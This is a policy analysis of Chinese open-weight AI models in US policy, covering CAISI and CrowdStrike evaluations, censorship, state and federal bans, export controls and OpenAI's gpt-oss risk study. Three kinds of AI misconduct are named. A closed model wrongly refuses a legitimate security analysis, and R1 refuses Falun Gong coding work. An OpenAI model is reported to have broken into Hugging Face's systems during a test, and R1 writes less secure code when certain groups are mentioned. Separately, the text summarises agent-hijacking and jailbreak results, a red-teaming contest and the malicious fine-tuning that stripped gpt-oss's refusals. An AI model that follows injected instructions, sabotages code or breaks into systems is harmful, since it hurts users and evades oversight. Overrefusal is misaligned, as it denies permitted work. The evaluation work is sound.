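NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. The testers ran DeepSeek's weights themselves instead of using the company's service, as TechRepublic noted, so the results apply to the models people download.

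The most serious finding for users was about agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login credentials. A company that lets an agent read its staff's email could be harmed this way even if it kept all its data on its own servers.

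CAISI also measured how often the models complied with malicious requests after a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training) and how often they repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives. The jailbreak figures in the table come from NIST, and the login-code and narrative figures come from TechRepublic.

| What CAISI measured | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
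| Attempts to pass on two-factor login codes after a hijacking attack | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Compliance with overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Answers in line with misleading Party narratives, in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% |
| Answers in line with misleading Party narratives, in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% |

NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many of these narratives as the American models did. The ratio is large partly because the American rate is so low. V3.1 avoided the narratives in 95% of its English answers to politically sensitive questions. Someone who mostly asks about nonpolitical subjects would encounter them even less often.

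The jailbreak result matters to a company that runs a public chatbot, because customers could get the chatbot to produce embarrassing material. It matters less for someone determined to misuse the model, who can fine-tune the refusals away.

CAISI also challenged DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap, finding that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to reach a similar level of performance across the 13 performance benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the model as GPT-5-mini. A model with a low price per token can still cost more to use if it needs more text or more attempts to finish a task. CAISI's cost comparison had no bearing on whether DeepSeek's models were safe, and a later comparison favored DeepSeek on most benchmarks. In May 2026, CAISI reported that the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American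 equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

### How fair was the comparison?

Hartford called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". His best evidence was the announcement, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick thanked the president, said that "American AI dominates" and said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's results do not support a conclusion that broad. They concern three models from one company, and none of the tests showed that DeepSeek's foreign ownership had caused the weaknesses. Hartford thought DeepSeek had spent less on safety training.

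He also complained that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models. In fact CAISI had included gpt-oss, which has open weights, but it left out Llama and Mistral. The choice of comparison makes a large difference. In its announcement, CAISI stressed that DeepSeek lagged behind the best American models. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 40%. Yet in scores that CAISI published that December, V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of eight benchmarks and lost only on the two that tested hacking. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix faults in real software, V3.1 scored 54.8% and gpt-oss 42.6%.

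NIST's announcement gave only a combined figure for the American models on hijacking and jailbreaks, so readers could not tell whether DeepSeek was weak for an open-weight model or only compared with closed ones. Hartford said gpt-oss was also very easy to jailbreak, but he offered no measurements.

Closed models have another advantage in such tests because their operators can add filters around them. In its July 2026 evaluations of safeguards, CAISI left these protections on for the American hosted models and ran the Chinese models without any, as a company hosting them itself might. That comparison is sensible for a customer choosing between two products, but some of the gap may come from the filters rather than the models. Hartford recommended that anyone running an open model add a filter.

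His objection to CAISI's private benchmarks is weaker. Tom's Hardware listed many public ones, including AgentDojo, which CAISI used for the hijacking tests. CAISI wrote its own censorship test because no standard one existed, and outsiders cannot easily check its choice of questions. But developers cannot train their models on private tests. When CAISI evaluated V4 Pro, the model was about level with two-month-old American models on DeepSeek's published benchmarks, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which included private tests.

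The most useful check on CAISI's fairness is its July 2026 *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covered a new open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI tested the model with 31 publicly available hijacking attacks, hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. When automated software searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models CAISI tested, though fewer than the closed American ones. An agency intent on portraying every Chinese model as dangerous would have had little reason to publish these results. They also show that a Chinese developer can greatly reduce the weakness CAISI found in DeepSeek, so a rule based on the 2025 results would penalise Z.ai for DeepSeek's failings.

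American models are vulnerable too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but some models were hijacked far more often than others, and more capable models were not always more secure. A company could use such results to choose a model without considering where its developer is based.

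### CrowdStrike's test of code for Tibet

On 20 November 2025 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Its researchers ran the full-size R1 weights themselves to rule out the effects of any filter on DeepSeek's app or API.

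The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a cybersecurity company in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. The descriptions were irrelevant to the coding. They sent each combination to each model five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model, and another language model scored the resulting code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human checked 85 of the responses and found that the scoring model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

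R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without a trigger in the prompt, and CrowdStrike considered it a capable coding model. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. That is an increase of about eight percentage points, or 43% of the baseline, which CrowdStrike described as almost 50%. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

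The effect is modest, and the Tibet figure is based on only 250 responses. About 68 were vulnerable, compared with the 48 expected from the baseline. With 121 descriptions, some would look bad by chance. CrowdStrike says that several of the differences were statistically significant but does not say whether it adjusted for the number of comparisons. The clustering of the worst results around subjects that Beijing censors is more persuasive than the Tibet figure alone.

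In a second experiment, the researchers asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community. It produced a working site with sign-up forms and an administrator's page, but the site did not check who was logged in, so anyone could open that page and see users' private data. The researchers repeated the request several times, and the site had severe flaws each time. The website R1 built for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

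R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. It often planned the task in detail in its reasoning, then replied that it could not help. CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch" because the researchers' setup had no outside filter, so the refusal had to come from the weights.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write the insecure code, and did not call it a backdoor. The researchers hypothesized that training the model to follow the Party's line might have taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, which then affected its work on unrelated tasks. Other researchers had already found that narrow training could change a model's behavior more broadly, and had named this emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike said other companies' models might react similarly to different words, but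 it published trigger rates only for R1, so readers cannot tell from its figures how unusual the model is.

A Tibetan organisation that uses R1 to build software would still be more likely to get insecure code, whether or not anyone intended it. Since the organisation would not know to look for the problem, its best protection is to review all generated code for security, which is good practice with any model.

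### Censorship in the weights

Running a model on your own computer does not remove political censorship that its developer trained into it. The strength of that censorship depends heavily on the language used. In a December 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that answers from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. These rates are not comparable with those from CAISI's earlier DeepSeek evaluation because it had since expanded its set of questions.

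The slant also appears in answers to questions that are not about China. CEPA, a Washington think tank, cited an example when describing an Estonian report on DeepSeek. Asked about the atrocities in Bucha, the Ukrainian town that Russian forces occupied in 2022, DeepSeek acknowledged international concern in vague terms and added that China had always supported peace and dialogue. CEIAS, a European research institute on Asia, asked Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 how various countries see the world. One answer, about Australia, turned into praise for the Chinese Communist Party's leadership. Across the ten topics where Party framing was most common, it was significant in 24% of answers in English and 59% in Mandarin.

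American models have a milder version of the same problem. Osmonbekov (2026) described research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A study in *Nature* found evidence that Chinese state media gets into models' training data and can influence their answers about China. Some of the slant in a Chinese model may therefore come from the Chinese-language internet, and would persist even if its developer ignored the censors. Deliberate training adds to the slant. Colville (2026), in *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan*, described a study in which researchers from Berkeley and Google DeepMind used various methods to extract censored political knowledge from Qwen3 and Kimi K2. They thought such models would be useful for studying how AI systems withhold information they have.

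If the facts are still in a model, further training may bring them out. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, July 2026) gives an example in which a DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model distilled from it answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in internment facilities. But CrowdStrike found that a smaller model DeepSeek had distilled from R1 often had even stronger biases than R1. Three studies summarised in UnderReported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* also found traces of Chinese government controls in products built on Chinese models, in languages including Japanese, Thai and Hindi.

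Developers who adapt a Chinese model therefore have to check for censorship in each language their customers use. Fedasiuk, who listed the models' security among the threats he described in 2026, told Rest of World that developers could train the censorship out after release and label products built on Chinese models. He thought these steps would deal with the risk without a ban.

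## The first bans, and what US law can do about a downloaded model

By the time CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, at least six US states had banned DeepSeek from government devices. Officials in New York, Virginia, Iowa and Pennsylvania acted in February, and those in South Dakota and Oklahoma in March, according to the law firm Covington (2025). The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, noted that the Pentagon and Capitol Hill had also banned the chatbot.

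The state bans vary in how they treat open weights. South Dakota banned only DeepSeek's app, on devices the state owns or leases. Oklahoma barred staff from downloading or accessing DeepSeek's models on state devices and from entering state data into "any product using DeepSeek", which would include an American company's service running R1 in an American data centre.

US Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act in February 2025, and 21 state attorneys general urged Congress to pass it. The broader No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June, would have a federal council list AI from China and other adversary countries, and would bar agencies from buying or using it without an exemption. Federal restrictions still covered only DeepSeek in November 2026, when two House committee chairmen called for a ban on all Chinese models in government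 systems, as Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reported.

### Federal bans on DeepSeek

Congress passed a binding ban in December 2025 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. Section 1532 (reprinted in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*) gave the Pentagon 30 days to order the removal of all AI developed by DeepSeek or High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind it. The ban also covers AI from companies that High Flyer funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20%. Contractors may not use such AI to perform a Pentagon contract, but they may use it elsewhere in their business. The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers for research, testing and critical missions.

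The act requires the Secretary only to consider similar guidance on other Chinese developers. If he issues it, contractors must follow it too. Another clause bars DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems, according to AGORA.

The ban also covers "successor" AI, a term the act does not define. The law firm Freshfields noted that this wording reaches far beyond DeepSeek's current products. DeepSeek's next model is plainly a successor to R1, but it is less clear whether a model that an American company fine-tuned from R1 would count, because the clause refers to AI "developed by" DeepSeek.

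The Department of Homeland Security signed an order on 24 July 2026 telling civilian agencies, such as the Treasury and the State Department, to remove DeepSeek's products and any outside services built on its models, and not to buy more. The department issued the order under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing and made it public on 19 October, according to Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei's AI Chips* (2026).

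The department cited DeepSeek's servers in China, the personal details it collects at sign-up, and the possibility that it identifies users by their devices' characteristics. None of this explains why an agency should remove an American supplier's product that runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers, and the order did not include the department's evidence. CAISI's findings on agent hijacking would have been a better reason.

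Procurement bans are legally the simplest measures because they do not have to deal with copies already in circulation. A government chooses its own suppliers, so it can exclude a model as it would a brand of router. But it has no such control over private companies, and the Homeland Security order does not restrict their use of DeepSeek.

### Hawley's bill

Nine days after R1's release, Senator Josh Hawley, who had complained to Mark Zuckerberg about the LLaMA leak in 2023, introduced a much broader bill. The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* would ban imports of AI technology and intellectual property developed or produced in China, as well as exports of either to China, starting 180 days after enactment. It would cover anything that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, and its definition of technology includes circuit boards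 and operating systems.

Hawley also wanted to stop Americans from doing AI research in China or with any Chinese company or university. An organisation that broke this rule could be fined up to $100 million and an individual up to $1 million, and both would lose their federal contracts and grants. The offence would also become an aggravated felony under immigration law, which can lead to deportation for non-citizens.

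TechInformed (2025) reported that Hawley's bill would make it illegal to download R1, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison and fines of $100 million for companies. This mixes up two sets of penalties. The prison terms come from export-control law and would apply to wilful imports and exports, while the $100 million fine is for violating the research ban. The bill does not define "importation", so a court would have to decide whether it includes downloading a file. Even if it does, copying a model from one American server to another is not an import, and the bill does not ban using a model that is already in the country.

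Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, warned that the bill could damage the American technical lead it was supposed to protect. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it and has not acted on it since, according to LegiList. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Hawley would then have to reintroduce it in a Senate with a Democratic majority, which Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put at 56 to 44.

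### The drafts of summer 2025

The Trump administration considered going further than Congress had. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department circulated draft rules in summer 2025 that would have used its powers over supply chains against Chinese open models. That year it also considered putting several Chinese labs on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office discussed an advisory to discourage companies from using Chinese models. The White House considered an executive order that would have required American companies hosting these models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches.

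Officials who opposed more regulation killed all four plans, according to Axios's unnamed sources. The Decoder reported that the administration revived some of these ideas in July 2026, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3, then backed off again. Each plan would have used a different legal power, and a model that people have already downloaded raises different problems for each.

### The Entity List and Zhipu

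Commerce had already put the Chinese model developer Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, on the Entity List in January 2025, saying that the company's AI research advanced China's military modernisation, according to Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*. Zhipu replied that the decision "lacked factual basis" and would not substantially affect its business, TechCentral reported.

Because of the listing, anyone sending Zhipu goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence, which Commerce usually refuses. The listing does not stop Americans from receiving things from Zhipu. BIS, the Commerce bureau that runs the list, says in its *Entity List FAQs* (2016) that US companies may deal with listed firms. On a separate page about buying from a listed company, it notes that its authority covers only exports, re-exports and transfers. A person who downloads Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and runs it privately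 sends nothing back to the company.

In July 2026, Hugging Face, an American company, ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse an attack by an OpenAI model, which had broken into its systems during a test. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), it did so after an American closed model refused to help because its safeguards misclassified the request as hacking.

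Axios was therefore wrong, at least legally, to report that listing a lab would "effectively cut off" American access without a licence. A listing might still discourage companies, because BIS treats any transaction with a listed firm as a red flag, and a bank's lawyers may decide that a free model is not worth the trouble. Companies that handle restricted technical data have more reason to worry, since entering that data into a service hosted in China could itself be an illegal export. They can largely avoid this risk by running the weights themselves.

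Export law works much faster on American closed models. On 12 June 2026 Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled them worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Access to Fable returned on 1 July (National Law Review, *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*). The letter worked because Anthropic controlled the servers, whereas Zhipu could not withdraw GLM-5.2 from users who had downloaded it, even if Beijing and Washington both told it to.

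Commerce's January 2025 diffusion rule required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It exempted any model whose weights were already public, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). Commerce stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025 and formally removed the control on weights in November 2026.

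The November rule instead targets computing power. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence to receive advanced American chips if they supply more than a set amount of computing to Chinese companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). In early December, Congress was also close to adding further limits on chip sales to the next defence act, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. Restricting chips may delay or weaken the next GLM, but it does nothing about the GLM that people already have.

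### Supply-chain rules, sanctions and duties on hosts

Commerce's supply-chain power fits downloaded models better than export law does because it applies to activity inside the United States. A 2019 executive order allows the department to block transactions, including import and use, involving communications technology from companies subject to a foreign adversary's jurisdiction. Commerce has used this power to restrict Chinese software in cars, and in January 2025 it began a process that could restrict Chinese drones, a step that Carnegie Endowment (2025) placed among a wider set of limits on Chinese technology.

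In 2024 the Commerce Department used its authority over foreign information technology against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. It banned sales to Americans and later updates, which antivirus software needs to stay useful. A downloaded model keeps working without updates, so Commerce would have to ban its use directly and then find out who was using it.

The department would also have to decide how much a Chinese model must be modified before it no longer counts as Chinese. Yeni Şafak reported that Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its flagship model on a Moonshot AI model. Exempting modified models would make the rule easy to avoid with a little fine-tuning, while covering every model derived from a Chinese one would penalise American companies for work they had mostly done themselves.

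The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law, lets the president sanction foreign companies by blocking their property and banning Americans from dealing with them. In April 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a bill that would have the government consider such sanctions and Entity listings for companies that copy American models, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026).

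Sanctions on DeepSeek would stop Americans from paying for its hosted service. It is less certain that they would cover someone who copies R1 from another user, pays nothing and never contacts DeepSeek. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that Treasury could not sanction the parts of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service, that were unchangeable code nobody could own or control. The government would have a stronger argument with R1 because DeepSeek still holds the copyright in its models.

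Just Security proposes that companies take complaints of stolen intellectual property to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports of infringing goods. But in 2015 another appeals court ruled that the commission's authority covers physical articles, not digital files sent over the internet. That ruling would be a direct obstacle to a complaint about downloaded weights.

Duties on cloud companies would probably have the largest practical effect, since few users own the hardware needed to run the biggest models. The executive order considered in 2025 would have required American hosts to guarantee the security of Chinese models. Nobody can rule out a backdoor in any large model, so a cautious host would stop offering the Chinese ones, and the order would in effect ban them. Earlier draft rules would have made American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, but did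 not address whose models those customers ran.

### Free speech and enforcement

A ban on weights would face a free-speech challenge, and the government would have a harder time defending a ban based on emergency powers. The 1977 emergency-powers law does not let the president restrict trade in "information or informational materials", an exception known as the Berman Amendment. Federal judges relied on it in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok. John Costello, who oversaw the creation of Commerce's supply-chain office, called the amendment "a proxy for the First Amendment" in comments about TikTok that CNAS republished. Commerce's supply-chain rules depend partly on the same law, so the exception could affect them too.

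Congress could avoid the Berman Amendment by passing a new law, but that law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that computer source code is protected speech. The government could argue that model weights are different because they are billions of numbers meant to operate a machine, while people write and read source code to exchange ideas. No court has settled whether model weights are protected speech.

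In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing TikTok's sale, chiefly because the app collected data on Americans that China could obtain. That reasoning would support a ban on DeepSeek's app, but to ban self-hosted weights the government would have to rely on evidence of hijacking, backdoors or help for criminals.

Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* objected that a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce because the weights can be downloaded. That is true of individuals, who can share a file over BitTorrent and rename it, but less true of large companies, which keep records, undergo audits and usually obey the law. A ban would therefore mainly change the behaviour of banks and software firms. But even lawful use is difficult to trace, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) acknowledged in its November report.

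In a piece published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, JP Schnapper-Casteras argues for regulating "conduct, not code" and compares the proposed bans with the US government's attempts to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. Schnapper-Casteras, who also works for a venture capital firm that invests in AI, would prosecute fraud and the theft of trade secrets, and let the government decline to buy products it distrusts. His approach deals well with misuse and copying, but it offers little against a backdoor, because the harmful conduct happens in China before anyone downloads the file.

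### A start-up in Ohio and a host in France

Schnapper-Casteras asked how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up improves and a European company then hosts. For example, an Ohio start-up might download GLM-5.2 from an American website, fine-tune it to review contracts and send the new weights to a French cloud company that serves customers in Europe and the United States.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on this arrangement |
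|---|---|---|
| State and federal bans on DeepSeek | Adopted between February 2025 and July 2026 | None, because the model comes from Zhipu |
| Entity List | Zhipu listed since January 2025 | None, unless the start-up sends Zhipu controlled technology |
| Export licences for model weights | Removed in November 2026 | None |
| Hawley's bill | No action in committee since January 2025 | Unclear, since the download came from an American server |
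| Commerce supply-chain rule | Draft blocked in 2025 | Could cover the start-up and the host's American customers |
| Sanctions on Zhipu | Considered and dropped in July 2026 | Could deter the start-up, subject to a court challenge |
| Security duties on American hosts | Draft order blocked in 2025 | None, because the host is French |

The start-up exports its weights from the United States when it sends them to France, but even the old diffusion rule would not have required a licence for this. The rule exempted closed models built from published weights as long as the extra training stayed below a limit, and fine-tuning a model to read contracts would fall far below it.

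The Pentagon could do more than the table suggests. Zhipu's place on the Entity List is enough for the Secretary of Defense to bar its AI under section 1532, and contractors would then have to stop using it on Pentagon work. A contractor that bought the start-up's product might not know it was built on GLM-5.2, and the act does not specify whether the fine-tuned version would still count as Zhipu's AI.

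Only a supply-chain rule would clearly cover a private start-up, and only if Commerce wrote it to include modified models. Commerce could then order the start-up to stop and tell Americans not to buy the French service, but the French company could keep serving its European customers from the copy it already had. A duty on American hosts would make things slightly worse for Washington, because it would give other start-ups a reason to move their models to France as well.

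## August 2025: gpt-oss and the return of US labs to open releases

By the summer of 2025, worry about Chinese models had also become a reason to publish American ones. On 23 July the White House issued its AI Action Plan, on which OpenAI and Anthropic had commented in March. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the text. Its passage on open models starts with practical advantages. Start-ups can adapt open models without depending on one supplier, academics often need the weights for rigorous experiments, and many businesses and governments hold sensitive data that they cannot send to the developer of a closed model.

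The passage also says that open models could become global standards in parts of business and research, which gives them "geostrategic value", and that the United States should have leading ones "founded on American values". President Biden's executive order on AI had said little about open models. Nathan Lambert noted in his newsletter, Interconnects, that it mainly grouped them with other models that needed testing before release if their training used more than 10^26 computing operations.

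The new plan left the choice between open and closed release to developers. It recommended cheaper access to computing for start-ups and academics, and asked NTIA to help smaller businesses adopt open models. None of the actions under that heading would fund the training of a leading open model.

The order to test Chinese models comes just before this passage, under a heading about free speech and American values. Under the order, CAISI was to study frontier models from China for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publish the results as appropriate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the order was clearly a response to the growing popularity of Chinese models. The plan also called for national-security evaluations, which the law firm Steptoe said could cover the use of foreign AI systems in the United States. CAISI's evaluation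 of DeepSeek two months later covered both security and censorship.

Self-hosting protects data whichever country a model comes from, so the plan's reasons for preferring American open models were about influence, meaning the values in a model's answers and which country sets the standard.

### What OpenAI published

On 5 August, 13 days after the plan, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss*, 2025). The larger model has 117 billion parameters, uses 5.1 billion to produce each token, and runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory. The smaller one needs 16 GB, which many laptops have. The Apache 2.0 licence lets people use, change and sell both.

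On OpenAI's own reasoning tests, the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, came close to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller closed models, but it did worse on factual questions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b answered 17% of a set of 4,000 short factual questions correctly and 78% wrongly, compared with 23% and 75% for o4-mini. OpenAI attributed the gap to size and noted that web search usually reduces such errors.

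Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI did not reveal the architecture, training data or methods behind its most advanced models, including GPT-5, whose release was expected that month. Experts therefore said the gpt-oss models were not fully "open".

In the launch post, OpenAI gave practical reasons similar to the White House's. It said open models would help smaller organisations and emerging markets that could not afford closed ones, and that early partners such as the French telecoms company Orange were exploring uses that included running the models on their own premises. OpenAI also wrote that wide access to open models made in the US "helps expand democratic AI rails", meaning the infrastructure on which other people build their products. Lehane had likewise argued to the White House in March that friendly countries should build on American models. OpenAI did not mention China in the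 post, but Fortune connected the release to DeepSeek's success and Altman's "wrong side of history" remark.

### Training the model to do harm

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous someone else could make it. Developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that refusal rates describe only the published model, which an attacker can retrain. The OpenAI researchers therefore retrained gpt-oss to be harmful themselves and measured the result, a method they called malicious fine-tuning.

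The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They studied biology and cybersecurity. They left out the ability to improve AI systems, which OpenAI also tracks, because gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level of it.

The researchers first removed gpt-oss's refusals through further training that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it on specialist questions and on using a web browser. The model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the researchers had o3, a stronger closed model, insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

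For cybersecurity, the researchers used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The model could use a command line and the web, but the researchers blocked sites with published solutions.

OpenAI's researchers compared the results with o3 and three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. They also included scores from human experts where they could. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", its term for capability that significantly increases the risk of severe harm. In biology, a model at that level would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

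In OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It still did not match human experts at correcting laboratory procedures. It was generally the strongest open model, though often by a small margin. It was about level with Kimi K2 on practical laboratory knowledge and slightly ahead of R1-0528 at finding errors in published procedures. It clearly beat all three Chinese models only on a new test built from experts' unpublished procedures.

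The cybersecurity training barely helped, and the retrained model remained behind o3. Neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. The researchers estimated that the retrained model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time, that hacking practice did not fix.

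As an advertised safeguard, OpenAI had filtered hazardous material from the training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction. Reducing the data had little visible effect, which casts doubt on the safeguard, although the researchers thought this might also mean that an attacker would gain little by putting the data back.

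Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, but would not substantially advance it. They acknowledged that their training data was small, their tools were simple and some of the differences were within the margin of error. They also did not retrain the Chinese models as they had gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and overestimated the risk that gpt-oss added.

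### Outside review

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: METR, a non-profit that tests AI for dangerous capabilities; SecureBio, a biosecurity group; and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. Among other changes, it added training data about laboratory errors and introduced the test built from unpublished procedures.

METR (2025) described how narrow its review was. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published review, and OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea, or what would happen if a better-funded group retrained the model more extensively. METR gave the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the new weights for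 others to build on.

METR's main unresolved concern was the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. OpenAI had not published the scores that would make a model "High", and told METR it decided by weighing all the evidence. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them or explain its reasons.

The classification seemed to depend heavily on a single benchmark. METR noted that o3 already beat expert scores on three of four biology tests and fell short only on ProtocolQA, which covers errors in laboratory procedures. One reviewer suggested dropping ProtocolQA because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly, but OpenAI refused, saying this would leave a major gap. The new test gave some independent support for OpenAI's position, since o3 also scored below the expert threshold on it. But outsiders still could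 not tell how close gpt-oss had come to the High threshold. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, launched in July, as High because it had crossed that threshold or come close enough to it.

### How a Chinese release lowers the risk of an American one

SecureBio had compared the retrained gpt-oss with R1-0528, then the strongest open model available for the purpose. OpenAI's model scored three to five points higher on average, even when R1-0528 could browse the web. During the review, Moonshot released Kimi K2 and Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking. In its own comparisons, OpenAI found both competitive with the retrained gpt-oss, and it cited this in the model card as confirmation that its release would not significantly advance the state of the art.

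The result changed because OpenAI was measuring marginal risk, not because gpt-oss had become safer. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous knowledge. An American model that scores 45 would add five points if released, but only one if a Chinese company had published a model that scores 44 the week before.

The reasoning is sound for a single decision, because withholding the American model would do little to stop an attacker who can download the Chinese one. But once the American model is out, the same reasoning applies to the next Chinese model, which adds nothing unless it scores above 45. If four companies in turn each add only four points, attackers gain 16. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and said that developers should also judge a model's absolute level of risk. OpenAI did so with gpt-oss, which it released partly because it judged the model to be below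 High.

A US ban on Chinese models would hardly change the calculation, because attackers could still get the weights abroad and the models would still count as available. An American company could support such a ban and still cite the banned models as evidence that its own release was harmless.

### American open models after gpt-oss

OpenAI's later open releases were narrower. In October 2025 it published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that check text against a safety policy. OpenAI decided that the worst-case results for gpt-oss also covered these models, because it had added no biological or cybersecurity data. In April 2026 it released Privacy Filter, a small model that finds and masks personal details, according to Machine Herald's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter as Open-Weight Apache 2.0 Model* (2026). The releases OpenAI listed between 9 July and 4 November 2026 include GPT-6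 Astra and several other closed models, but no new open-weight language model.

Other American companies took up the work.

| Company | Open-weight releases since August 2025 | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss, gpt-oss-safeguard, Privacy Filter | Closed models |
| Nvidia | Nemotron family, including Nemotron 3 Ultra | Chips |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling (July 2026), Inkling 2 Small | Tools for customising models |
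| Reflection AI | Beam (October 2026) | Private installations for companies and governments |
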